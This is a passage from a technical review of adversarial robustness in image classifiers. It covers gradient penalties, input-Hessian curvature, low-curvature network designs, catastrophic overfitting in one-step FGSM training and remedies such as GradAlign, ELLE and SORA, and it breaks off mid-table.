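The ReLU network's ordinary accuracy collapsed, which points to a failure of training. If the first reason were the only one, the network should have reached a small gradient and good ordinary accuracy but still been easy to fool. Adversarial training found weights that made a ReLU ResNet-50 both accurate and fairly robust, so suitable weights do exist.

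A single hidden unit illustrates what can go wrong. Let its contribution to a score be v·σ(wx + b), with z = wx + b, so that the slope is vwσ′(z). The squared slope changes with the bias b at the rate

2v²w²·σ′(z)·σ″(z).

For v = 1, w = 2, b = 0 and x = 0.1, a ReLU unit has a squared slope of 4. Lowering b below −0.2 would switch the unit off at this input and reduce the penalty to zero. But σ″ is zero here, so the penalty's derivative with respect to b is also zero, and gradient descent on the penalty leaves b unchanged. With softplus, that derivative is about 1.1, so gradient descent lowers b.

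In *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, Etmann (2019) derived the corresponding formulas for deep networks. In a ReLU network, a penalty on the slopes of the scores provides no training signal for the biases. A penalty on the slope of the loss provides some, because the loss gradient also depends on the predicted probabilities. The weights receive a signal in both cases. The penalty also jumps whenever a change in the weights moves a crease across a training image, but Etmann argues that averaging over a batch smooths these jumps enough that they cause little trouble in practice. The experiment behind that argument used a tiny network fitted to a sine curve, so it is weak evidence about ResNet-50.

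The missing signal makes training harder but not impossible. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) applied a gradient penalty to a ResNet-18 with a softplus so sharp that it was almost a ReLU. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.1 rose from 37.6% to 61.1%, with hardly any loss on unperturbed images. This attack is small, and they chose the strongest penalty that did not reduce ordinary accuracy. The ReLU collapse on ImageNet may therefore occur only with the much stronger penalty needed there. Even with smooth activations, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that training at that strength failed without an adaptive optimizer and a low initial learning rate.

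An experiment on adversarial training separates the two explanations more clearly. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet against one-step attacks and measured its accuracy under 200-step PGD at a budget of 4/255. With ordinary ReLU, accuracy was 33.0%. They then kept ReLU in the forward pass but replaced its derivative with that of a sharp softplus in the backward pass. Robust accuracy rose to 34.5% when they made this change only for computing the attacks, 35.8% when they made it only for updating the weights, and 36.9% when they made it for both. Using the softplus in the forward pass as well gave 38.7%.

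About two thirds of the gain therefore came while the finished network was still an ordinary ReLU network, which is not smooth. For adversarial training, at least, smoothness helps mainly by improving the gradients used in training. Using the same technique with a gradient penalty would directly test the trainability explanation.

### What the penalty does to curvature

The geometric explanation still has support, because the gradient penalty reduced curvature in the Swin transformer even though the penalty does not compute curvature. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured curvature by estimating the largest absolute eigenvalue of the input Hessian at 3,200 validation images. The average was roughly a million for the ordinary network, 0.79 with the gradient penalty and 0.75 after adversarial training.

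Srinivas and colleagues offer a partial explanation. The Hessian of the loss is the sum of two parts. The first comes from the curvature of cross-entropy and grows with the square of the scores' slopes, so halving the slopes divides it by about four. The second comes from the curvature of the scores themselves, which a gradient penalty doesn't limit directly. In a ReLU network, the scores have creases instead of smooth curvature, and a gradient penalty computed at the image can't measure them.

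The two robust networks have nearly equal eigenvalues at the images, but the penalized one is less smooth around them. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues followed the straight path from an image to its attacked version and found that the slope increased in both networks, but faster in the penalized one, where curvature relative to slope also rose more sharply. The penalized network's average departure from linearity between random points within the budget was more than twice that of the adversarially trained network. A penalty at the image does not prevent the network from curving farther away, which probably accounts for much of the remaining 4.5-point gap.

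### Low-curvature networks

If the gradient penalty leaves some curvature behind, an obvious next step is to build the network so that it can't bend much anywhere. As the section on whole-network bounds showed, a hidden unit contributes vσ″(z)wwᵀ to the input Hessian, so an activation with a small second derivative should help. Limiting σ″ is not enough, though. A softplus of sharpness β,

s_β(t) = log(1 + e^(βt))/β,

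has a largest second derivative of β/4, and it also equals s₁(βt)/β. A network with β = 1 can therefore copy one with β = 100 exactly, by making the incoming weights 100 times larger and the outgoing weights 100 times smaller. The architecture has to control the weights as well.

Srinivas and colleagues do this with three components:

- **Centered softplus** subtracts (log 2)/β from s_β, so that the function is zero at t = 0. Ordinary softplus has the value (log 2)/β there, which grows without limit as β shrinks and builds up from layer to layer. The centered version approaches the straight line t/2 for small β and ReLU for large β. Each layer learns its own β.
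- **Spectral normalization** divides every convolution or fully connected layer by its spectral norm.
- **Lipschitz-bounded batch normalization** caps the factor by which a normalization layer can stretch its input at a learned value γ. Fixing the cap at 1 made training diverge or fail to start.

The training loss then includes a penalty on the sum of the β values and the sum of log γ. The penalty requires no input gradients or second backward pass. The group call the result a low-curvature neural network (LCNN).

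The effect can be measured by normalized curvature, which is the size of the input Hessian divided by the size of the gradient. Multiplying the loss by a constant doesn't change this ratio, so it separates how much a function bends from how steep it is. If normalized curvature never exceeds C, the gradient can grow by a factor of at most e^(Cr) over a distance r. One drawback is that the ratio becomes very large where the gradient is close to zero, even if the Hessian is modest.

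The next table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with accuracy under PGD at two ℓ2 budgets.

| Training | Gradient size | Normalized curvature | Unperturbed | ℓ2 0.1 | ℓ2 0.2 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% | 37.6% | 16.1% | 100 |
| LCNN | 22.0 | 70 | 77.2% | 39.7% | 17.7% | 160 |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% | 61.1% | 38.1% | 270 |
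| LCNN and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3% | 63.4% | 42.7% | 350 |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5% | 61.3% | 39.0% | 500 |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0% | 64.7% | 45.0% | 500 |

The LCNN design cut normalized curvature by about three quarters but improved robustness by only two points, because the network's gradient was still large. The gradient penalty improved robustness by more than 23 points. Once the gradient was small, lower curvature helped more, adding 2.3 points at the smaller perturbation budget and 4.6 at the larger. This fits the quadratic model, in which the effect of curvature grows with the square of the distance. CURE and the gradient penalty ended with the same gradient size and nearly the same robustness, even though CURE penalizes the change in the gradient and took almost twice as long per epoch.

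The ranking mostly held under a stronger targeted attack. Accuracy under this attack was 50.3% with the gradient penalty, 52.5% with the combination, 55.2% with adversarial training and 60.8% with CURE plus a gradient penalty, which lowered ordinary accuracy by about 2.5 points. Square Attack found fewer adversarial examples than the targeted attack in every network, so there was no obvious sign of gradient masking. All these results are for perturbations much smaller than those usually tested on CIFAR, and they don't establish that a low-curvature design would keep its advantage against larger ones.

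Centered softplus alone lowered normalized curvature to 57, and bounded batch normalization alone lowered it to 66. Both values are slightly lower than the full design's, so not every component was necessary. With spectral normalization alone, curvature was 359, higher than in the ordinary network. Srinivas and colleagues suspect that the unconstrained normalization layers offset the limits on the convolutions, much as larger weights can offset a flatter activation.

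They also found that gradients and Hessians were more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, while normalized curvature differed by at most 15%. So a small gradient on the training set is a poor estimate of the gradient on a new image.

### The stability of gradient explanations

The input gradient is also used to explain predictions. A map of its values shows which pixels most affect the loss or a class score. The map is of little use if an invisible change to the image rearranges it without changing the predicted class.

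Srinivas and colleagues prove that over a distance r, the gradient changes by at most Cr·e^(Cr) relative to its original size, which is roughly Cr for short distances. For r = 0.01, the average normalized curvatures in the table give a Cr of 2.7 for the ordinary network and 0.25 for the LCNN with a gradient penalty. The ordinary network's gradient map could therefore change completely, while the LCNN's would keep most of its pattern. Their measurements followed this trend, with about a tenfold improvement in stability for the low-curvature networks. However, they perturbed the images with random noise, and an attacker trying to change the map could change it more.

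Kinks in the network cause more difficulty in theory than in practice. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) proves stability results that require a continuous gradient, which GELU and SiLU networks have and ReLU networks lack. But its method improved measured stability just as much on the ReLU-based networks. The theorem can be extended to ReLU networks by averaging the network's output over small random changes to the input, which smooths out the kinks. SmoothGrad, an established explanation method, does the equivalent by averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image. *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* (2025) makes the related point that lacking a finite curvature constant doesn't by itself make ReLU networks unstable.

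Robust training also changes where the large slopes are. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that in the ordinary Swin transformer, large slopes tended to lie away from the image's edges, with a correlation of −0.44 between slope and edge strength on logarithmic scales. With either the gradient penalty or adversarial training, the correlation was +0.57. They then trained a network to align the gradient of a class score with the image's edges, without penalizing the gradient's size, and it reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The gradient's pattern therefore seems to be more than a side effect of robustness, though the alignment term may have indirectly reduced the gradient's size.

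### Does less activation curvature always help?

The activation with the smallest second derivative may not be the best choice. In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) tested ReLU, GELU, SiLU, Mish (which is similar to SiLU) and LiSHT (which multiplies t by tanh(t)) in a ResNet-18. They used PGD for training and a stronger version of it for testing, at 8/255. They confirmed that activations with a higher second derivative gave the trained network a larger top eigenvalue in its input Hessian. The table gives accuracy under attack. "Early stopping" means keeping the version that did best on a separate set of validation images.

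| Activation | Largest σ″ | CIFAR-10, training | CIFAR-10, test | CIFAR-10, early stopping | CIFAR-100, test | CIFAR-100, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 2 | 92.3% | 47.2% | 50.3% | 18.6% | 22.5% |
| ReLU | none | 82.5% | 49.3% | 51.1% | 18.8% | 25.9% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 65.5% | 49.3% | 50.2% | 21.6% | 26.3% |
| Mish | 0.64 | 57.0% | 49.2% | 49.6% | 24.3% | 25.9% |
| SiLU | 0.50 | 56.2% | 48.9% | 49.4% | 24.3% | 25.8% |

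Activation functions with low curvature sharply reduced overfitting, the gap between robust accuracy on training images and on new ones. But on CIFAR-10, almost all of the reduction came from lower robust accuracy on the training images. On CIFAR-100, SiLU ended 5.5 points ahead of ReLU on the test set, but stopping the ReLU network early removed the difference. A low-curvature activation works as a regularizer, and early stopping can often have the same effect.

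Smoothness isn't needed for this effect. Singla and colleagues also varied leaky ReLU's slope for negative inputs and used the difference between its two slopes as a rough measure of curvature. With a slope of 0.5, the robust accuracy gap was 4 points, compared with 33 for ordinary ReLU, and test accuracy was about the same.

Making SiLU sharper, which increases its curvature, improved robustness on the test set. As its largest second derivative rose from 0.25 to 5, robust test accuracy at the end of training rose from 45.2% to 50.6%, even though the gap between training and test robust accuracy grew from under 2 points to nearly 39.

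In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) extended this range. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three forms of adversarial training, using softplus, SiLU and a third, related function, each with adjustable sharpness. Under AutoAttack, robustness peaked when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10 and fell on either side. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the three functions reached 54.5% to 54.8% robust accuracy with a maximum second derivative of 7, compared with 51.4% for ReLU, 51.7% for GELU and 48.1% for standard SiLU. They ran each setting only once, so small differences between neighbouring settings mean little, but the agreement among the three functions makes the broad peak more believable.

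Their explanation of the peak is weaker. They argue that activations in this range lead to flatter minima, and they found that a measure of curvature was lowest there. But that measure uses the Hessian with respect to the weights, not the inputs, and rescaling the weights can change this Hessian without changing robustness, as the first section explained. They also measured it in ordinarily trained networks, whereas the robustness figures come from adversarially trained ones. The measurements therefore don't show how much the loss curves around an image.

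The range from 4 to 10 is also unlikely to be universal, since a network can trade activation sharpness against weight size. The numbers probably depend on the normalization layers, which set the typical size of an activation's input. The slope of a softplus with a largest second derivative of 7 rises from 0.12 to 0.88 between −0.07 and 0.07. If the inputs have a standard deviation of 1, about 94% of them fall outside that interval, where the function is close to a ReLU. Xie and colleagues got a different ordering on ImageNet, where standard SiLU, with a largest second derivative of 0.5, reached 42.3% robust accuracy and a softplus with 2.5 reached 38.7%.

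These results suggest that less curvature is not always better. In the quadratic model, lowering the curvature of the loss increases the distance to the boundary if the margin and the gradient stay the same, but changing the activation alters the margin and the gradient as well as the curvature. An activation with very little curvature makes the network closer to linear, and such a network may be unable to give the training images large margins.

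## Why does one-step adversarial training suddenly fail?

Adversarial training with FGSM takes two forward and two backward passes per batch, compared with eleven of each for ten-step PGD. FGSM training works only while the loss stays nearly linear across the perturbation budget. Training can destroy that linearity within a single epoch. The network then resists FGSM attacks better than before but has almost no defence against PGD attacks.

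### When one step is enough

FGSM uses only the sign of each partial derivative of the loss at the image, so it finds the worst ℓ∞ perturbation if none of these signs change within the box of allowed perturbations. But derivatives close to zero change sign when the gradient varies even slightly, so with thousands of input values the loss has to be nearly linear for FGSM to find the worst perturbation.

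For example, let t measure the distance along the FGSM direction, with t = 1 at the full budget, and suppose the loss is 0.3 + 2t − 2t². The loss rises from 0.3 at the image to 0.8 at t = ½, then falls back to 0.3 at t = 1. With two classes, the network is wrong wherever the loss exceeds 0.69. FGSM jumps to t = 1, where the answer is still correct, while PGD can stop halfway and find a mistake. The curvature is negative, which normally helps the defender by making the loss level off. Here it does harm because one-step training uses only the loss at t = 1.

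### The collapse

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked an 18-layer network during FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. For about 22 epochs, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so one step raised the loss nearly as much as many steps did. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. At the same time, gradients at nearby points stopped pointing in similar directions. Wong, Rice and Kolter had named this failure catastrophic overfitting earlier that year.

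Tests at other step sizes show what happens to the loss surface. *SORA* gives the accuracy of a collapsed CIFAR-10 network that had trained at 8/255:

| Budget | 3/255 | 5/255 | 9/255 | 13/255 | 17/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 38.17% | 91.33% | 58.07% | 49.33% | 41.18% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 0.19% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.07% | 0.04% |

A one-step attack of size 3/255 fools this network far more often than one of size 5/255. Plots of the loss show a bump close to the image that flattens out further along the FGSM direction, much like the curve in the example above. The paper calls this epsilon overfitting, because the network has learned to do well at particular perturbation sizes.

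Once the loss peaks before the end of the step, many FGSM examples have a lower loss than the images they came from. Training on these examples doesn't remove the peak and can make it worse, so the failure reinforces itself. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unperturbed images stayed at about 84%, so a developer who tracked only that figure and FGSM accuracy would have seen no problem. On PathMNIST, a set of small images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, accuracy on unperturbed images fell to 37%.

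The collapse can happen in shallow networks too. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also produced it in a network with one convolutional layer and a few filters, where even one filter could make the loss strongly nonlinear around an image.

### Random starts and shorter steps

Wong and colleagues addressed the failure by starting FGSM from a random point within the budget. They suggested that the random start worked by making the perturbations more varied, since plain FGSM always moves every input value by exactly ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running ten-step PGD and then pushing every input value to the edge of the budget. Training on these less varied perturbations gave 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD.

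Their own explanation was that a random start shortens the perturbation, because clipping the result back to the budget removes part of the step. At 8/255, with the recommended settings, the average ℓ2 length is about that of a plain FGSM step of 7/255. The gradient usually changes less over a shorter distance. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.35% accuracy under PGD, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start, while full-size FGSM steps gave 36.35%. All three runs used early stopping.

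A random start raised the largest perturbation budget at which one-step training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was again 0% at 10/255.

Perturbation length can't be the whole explanation. N-FGSM, a 2022 method by de Jorge and colleagues, adds noise of up to twice the budget, takes a full FGSM step from the noisy image and doesn't clip the total perturbation. Its perturbations are typically about one and a half times as long as FGSM's, yet it usually avoids the collapse on CIFAR-10. The gradient only has to remain accurate over the step from the noisy image, and the noise changes where each step ends.

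### GradAlign and ELLE

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, penalizes gradient variation directly. It compares the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point x + η within the budget:

GradAlign = cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η)).

GradAlign is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Training adds the penalty λ(1 − GradAlign) to the loss on the FGSM examples, where λ sets its strength. Unlike CURE's penalty on the difference between two gradients, this one depends only on direction, so it does not increase when the loss gets steeper but its gradient keeps the same direction. That suits FGSM, which uses only the signs of the slopes.

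In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's comparison, GradAlign was the only fast method that didn't collapse at large budgets, but differentiating the cosine takes double backpropagation. When *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* timed 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, FGSM with a random start took 0.86 hours, ten-step PGD 2.34 and GradAlign 3.02. GradAlign was therefore slower than ten-step PGD, even though it was meant to require less computation.

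ELLE, the method by Rocamora and colleagues described earlier, compares losses instead of gradients. For random points xₐ and x_b within the budget and a random mixing weight a, its penalty is

[ℓ((1 − a)xₐ + a·x_b) − (1 − a)ℓ(xₐ) − a·ℓ(x_b)]².

This penalty is zero for a linear loss. In the one-dimensional example, with points at t = 0 and t = 1 and a = ½, the loss is 0.8 at the midpoint and averages 0.3 over the two ends, so the penalty is (0.8 − 0.3)² = 0.25. For a quadratic loss, the bracket equals −½a(1 − a)dᵀHd, where d is the difference between the two points. ELLE therefore measures curvature, but along random directions, so it usually misses most of the curvature in the steepest directions.

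### PertAlign and its link to the Hessian

PertAlign, the measure that *SORA* introduces, compares the gradients at the two ends of the attack step itself. With x′ as the randomly perturbed starting point, v as the attack direction and α as the step size,

PertAlign = cos(∇ℓ(x′), ∇ℓ(x′ + αv)).

Training already computes the first gradient for the attack. The second comes from extending the backward pass that updates the weights by one layer, to the input. The measure therefore adds almost no computation.

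To see how it depends on curvature, let g be the first gradient and H the input Hessian at x′. For a small step, the second gradient is approximately g + αHv. The part of αHv that lies along g only changes the gradient's length. The perpendicular part, α(Hv)⊥, turns it through an angle of about α‖(Hv)⊥‖/‖g‖. Since the cosine of a small angle θ is about 1 − θ²/2,

1 − PertAlign ≈ ½α²·(‖(Hv)⊥‖/‖g‖)².

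If the perpendicular part of Hv is three times as long as g and the step is 0.1, the angle is about 0.3 radians and the formula gives a misalignment of 0.3²/2 = 0.045. The exact value for a quadratic loss is 0.042 when Hv has no component along g. At a step of 0.2, the formula gives 0.18 and the exact value is 0.14, so the approximation quickly loses accuracy as the step grows.

The formula also shows that PertAlign can miss a shrinking slope. If Hv points directly opposite g, the slope shrinks but the gradient keeps its direction, so PertAlign stays at 1 until the slope reverses. In the one-dimensional example, the slope reverses only at t = ½, the peak.

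### SORA's step rule

The training method SORA uses a related quantity that does respond to a shrinking slope. Let p = sign(g), and let g′ be the gradient after a step of αp. In a quadratic model, the loss along p rises by α‖g‖₁ + ½α²pᵀHp, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. If pᵀHp is negative, this peaks at α* = −‖g‖₁/(pᵀHp). Because pᵀg′ = ‖g‖₁ + α·pᵀHp, the two gradients are enough to locate the peak:

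α* = α/(1 − pᵀg′/‖g‖₁).

In the example, the slope goes from 2 to −2 over a full step, so the ratio is −1 and the best step is 1/(1 + 1) = ½. If the ratio is 1 or more, the loss isn't levelling off, and SORA uses the largest allowed step.

In practice, SORA replaces the α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02, averages the ratio over recent batches and applies the result to the next batch. It caps α* at twice the budget, then gives each input value its own random step between 0 and α*. At a budget of 8/255, the cap applies whenever the average ratio is above 0.68. On CIFAR-10, it applied for nearly all of training, so the curvature estimate had almost no effect there and the random step sizes probably account for most of the benefit. On PathMNIST, by contrast, removing the estimate lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%, whereas removing the random step sizes lowered it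 only to 45.35%.

### How early the measures give warning

*SORA* tracked several measures during an FGSM run on CIFAR-10 that collapsed. PertAlign and GradAlign began to fall at about batch 3,775, roughly 50 batches (an eighth of an epoch) before the FGSM and PGD accuracies visibly separated. The share of FGSM examples with a lower loss than their starting point rose only after the accuracies had separated, as did the difference between the network's outputs on original and attacked images. The timing of ELLE is less certain. It started to rise along with the two alignment measures according to the paper's appendix, but reacted later according to a figure caption. These times come from a single run, although PertAlign also fell during collapses on other datasets and networks.

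### Robustness, accuracy and cost

The next table gives *SORA*'s results at 8/255 for an 18-layer network. Robust accuracy is under AutoAttack.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unperturbed | CIFAR-10, robust | PathMNIST, unperturbed | PathMNIST, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 83.80% | 0.00% | 36.54% | 0.42% |
| FGSM, random start | 82.61% | 42.48% | 60.34% | 1.03% |
| GradAlign | 82.40% | 42.49% | 45.71% | 0.77% |
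| ELLE | 83.74% | 40.63% | 79.80% | 34.60% |
| N-FGSM | 79.05% | 43.95% | 74.86% | 1.90% |
| SORA | 79.90% | 43.83% | 84.88% | 35.54% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 83.78% | 42.30% | 83.49% | 40.84% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.37% | 46.15% | 77.62% | 50.70% |

On CIFAR-10, measuring gradient variation gave no advantage in robustness. GradAlign matched a plain random start, and N-FGSM, which only adds noise, matched SORA. The methods differed much more on PathMNIST, where GradAlign failed at all five penalty strengths tried but ELLE and SORA did not. However, two-step PGD was five points more robust than SORA with one extra forward and backward pass, so a developer with a difficult dataset may do better to use two-step PGD.

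The paper describes SORA as the only fast method that matches or beats the best results in every setting, but some of its results contradict this. With a WideResNet on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, robust accuracy was 14.31% for SORA and 16.58% for N-FGSM. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, accuracy under PGD was 27.12% for SORA and 29.23% for N-FGSM. In both cases, SORA traded some robustness for about six points more accuracy on unperturbed images.

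SORA takes about as long as FGSM. In the same tests, ELLE took twice as long and used three times the memory. Its penalty also grew so large on WideResNets that it caused numerical overflow, and ELLE's average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to 16.89%. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* found a much smaller slowdown for a variant called ELLE-A, which took 0.97 hours compared with 0.86 for FGSM with a random start.

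### The quadratic upper bound as a training loss

Another approach is to keep the weak attack and train on a more pessimistic loss. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* does this with the bound on cross-entropy described earlier. If an attack changes the scores f(x) by Δ, the training loss becomes

ℓ(f(x)) + Δᵀ∇_fℓ + ¼‖Δ‖²,

where ∇_fℓ is the gradient with respect to the scores. This is simply the predicted probabilities minus 1 for the correct class. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and an attack lowers that class's score by 1 and raises the other's by 1. The true loss goes from 0.11 to 0.60, while the bound is 0.11 + 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.81. The last term penalizes any change in the scores, even one that leaves the loss unchanged or lowers it. This should make it harder for a network to treat FGSM examples in a special way.

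The bound, when used throughout training on CIFAR-10, raised AutoAttack accuracy from 45.75% to 47.33% with GradAlign, from 45.17% to 47.00% with N-FGSM and from 43.52% to 45.51% with ELLE-A. Training took 0.12 to 0.25 hours longer. The largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, averaged over 1,000 test images, was generally smaller with the bound. Accuracy on unperturbed images usually fell (by 3.2 points with GradAlign), but a version that gradually returns to the ordinary loss recovered part of the drop.

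With a plain random start, however, robust accuracy dropped from 43.34% to 38.48%. The bound covers only the score change that the attack produced. If FGSM finds a weak perturbation, the bound doesn't limit the change that a stronger one would cause. The bound can therefore improve a method that already trains stably, but there is little reason to expect it to prevent the collapse by itself.

### Concentrated gradients and the norm of the attack

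Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, observe that the collapse is common with ℓ∞ attacks and rare with ℓ2 attacks. An ℓ2 attack follows the gradient g, while FGSM changes every input value by the same amount, however small its slope. The cosine between the two directions is ‖g‖₁/(‖g‖√d), where d is the number of input values. If only 300 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 slopes matter and those 300 are equal, the cosine is 0.31, and most of FGSM's step goes to input values that barely affect the loss. They found that gradients became sharply more concentrated when the collapse began.

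Their remedy replaces FGSM with a one-step attack under an ℓp norm, where p = 2 gives the gradient direction and very large p gives FGSM. This adaptive method chooses p separately for each image and lowers it when the gradient is concentrated. On ImageNet with a perturbation size of 6/255, plain FGSM training ended with 0.08% robust accuracy, N-FGSM with 17.12% and the adaptive method with 19.79%. In a separate benchmark, the adaptive method took 2% longer than FGSM training.

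This account overlaps with the one based on gradient variation. Mehouachi and Jabari show that repeated ℓ2 attack steps converge to a single perturbation when 2ε‖H‖/‖g‖ is below 1. This condition limits the curvature (H) relative to the slope (g). Lowering p also shortens the perturbation. For a CIFAR-10 image, its ℓ2 length is at most 78% of FGSM's at p = 32 and 61% at p = 16. Some of the benefit of lowering p may therefore come from the shorter step, as it did with random starts.

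### The collapse as a learned trigger

In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network choose a certain class whenever a trigger pattern appears in the input. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. They argue that the network learns to predict the label from the perturbation and neglects the image.

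Researchers added a training term that discourages perturbations from sharing a common pattern within each class. At a perturbation size of 16/255, FGSM training with a random start ended with 0% accuracy under AutoAttack without the term and 14.76% with it. They found that collapsed networks had a few weights far from their layer's average. Penalizing these outliers gave 15.70% accuracy and kept all three runs stable, while an ordinary penalty on large weights did not keep them all stable. One epoch of training on unperturbed images could rescue a collapsed network, but the collapse tended to return.

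Some of their measurements fit the trigger account less well. Within a class, FGSM perturbations were less alike than PGD perturbations, although a shared trigger should make them more alike. In collapsed networks, the perturbations for different classes also overlapped almost completely. Zhao and colleagues reply that the trigger is only a small part of the perturbation. The trigger account is also compatible with a distorted loss surface. A network that recognizes the full-size perturbation has a low loss at the end of the step but can still have a high loss halfway, where the pattern is weaker.

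Their tests also weaken the case for GradAlign, which collapsed in all three runs at a perturbation budget of 16/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had reported that it worked at large budgets. A difference in penalty strength or training schedule could explain the disagreement.

### Cause or symptom?

The definition of the collapse partly implies gradient variation. If the gradient were constant across the perturbation budget, FGSM and PGD would find equally harmful perturbations, and their accuracies could not separate. It is harder to tell whether gradient variation also starts the collapse. The 50-batch warning is consistent with that, but something else could cause the gradients to diverge first and the accuracies to separate soon afterwards.

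Experiments that change the training method are more informative. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (Sivashankar, 2021) found with a simple network that high local linearity may be enough to prevent the collapse but isn't necessary. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) simplified GradAlign by aligning the network's class scores instead of its gradients, which gave better results in half the training time. It then removed the alignment term and found that adding noise to the images was enough.

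The collapse therefore most likely starts with the attack used in training. When every step has the same length and follows a predictable direction, a network can lower its training loss at the end of the step without becoming robust along the way. This requires the gradient to change sharply in between, which weakens the next FGSM attack further. Gradient variation is thus the mechanism of the collapse and helps sustain it, but probably doesn't trigger it.

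PertAlign can still warn of this failure. An earlier method switched from FGSM to PGD training whenever PGD accuracy dropped, but measuring that accuracy took most of its time. *SORA* proposes using PertAlign as the signal instead, since it takes almost no computation and falls before PGD accuracy does.

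## Is low curvature a cause of robustness or a by-product?

Low curvature is probably a partial cause of robustness. Among networks with similarly small gradients, those with lower curvature tend to be harder to fool, but reducing the gradient has a much larger effect. No published study appears to have varied input curvature while holding gradient size and margins fixed, so the evidence comes from approximate comparisons. The case that flatness in the weights causes robustness is weaker, because this flatness can change without any change in robustness.

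### What adversarial training does to curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took ResNet-18 networks that already classified well and fine-tuned them on adversarial examples from DeepFool, an attack that looks for a nearby point on the decision boundary. They fine-tuned for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN, rather than training from scratch, to isolate the effect of the adversarial examples. They then estimated the eigenvalues of the input Hessian at 100 random test images and found that the average curvature had fallen sharply on both datasets.

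The effect also shows up in how well simple attacks work. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at 4/255.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Fine-tuning narrowed the gap between FGSM and 20-step PGD from 37.8 percentage points to 4.1. One step is now almost as effective as twenty, as expected if the gradient changes little within the perturbation budget.

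Average alignment over 1,000 test images rises from 0.43 to 0.90, so the curvature that remains after fine-tuning lies mostly along the gradient. A plausible reason is that fine-tuning removes much of the curvature of the scores but leaves the curvature of cross-entropy, which lies along the gradient when there are two classes.

The eigenvalues of the loss depend partly on how confident the network is, but multiplying all the scores by a positive constant changes that confidence without moving the decision boundary. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the boundary directly on CIFAR-10. For each image, they searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a perpendicular direction, and so on for up to 50 directions. In adversarially trained networks, the boundary was further from the images and flatter.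 The flattening was greater close to the images than midway between pairs of them, and smaller in random directions. The training method affected distance and curvature more than architecture or test accuracy did.

This makes it unlikely that the drop in curvature is only an effect of confidence. But adversarial training changed the distance and the curvature together, so we can't tell from the measurements whether one caused the other.

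### The causal argument

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether low curvature causes robustness by using CURE, which penalizes curvature without adversarial examples. If low curvature were only a side effect of adversarial training, this penalty should not make a network robust. But CURE achieved 83% to 90% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training in the original tests. The researchers concluded that the drop in curvature is "not a mere by-product" but causes the increase in robustness. CURE and adversarial fine-tuning also produced very similar sets of eigenvalues, and curvature fell as PGD accuracy rose during CURE training.

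The argument that low curvature causes robustness would be strong if CURE changed only curvature. The CURE paper proves that lower curvature increases the distance to the boundary when the gradient and the loss gap stay the same, but it doesn't report what happened to either during training. Srinivas and colleagues later found that CURE more than halved the average size of the gradient in their own CIFAR-100 networks. A curvature penalty can shrink the gradient because a network can lower the curvature of its loss by making the loss less steep.

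An experiment that changed only curvature could show that low curvature can produce robustness, but adversarial training might still work mainly in another way. The accuracy gap between CURE and adversarial training suggests that something else contributes to the robustness from adversarial training, although poor settings for CURE could explain part of the gap.

### Networks with similar gradients

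The same CIFAR-100 experiments come closest to a controlled comparison. The next table adds the size of the input Hessian and a network that combines softplus activations with weight decay, an ordinary penalty on large weights. Accuracy is measured under PGD attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 0.2.

| Training | Gradient size | Hessian size | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
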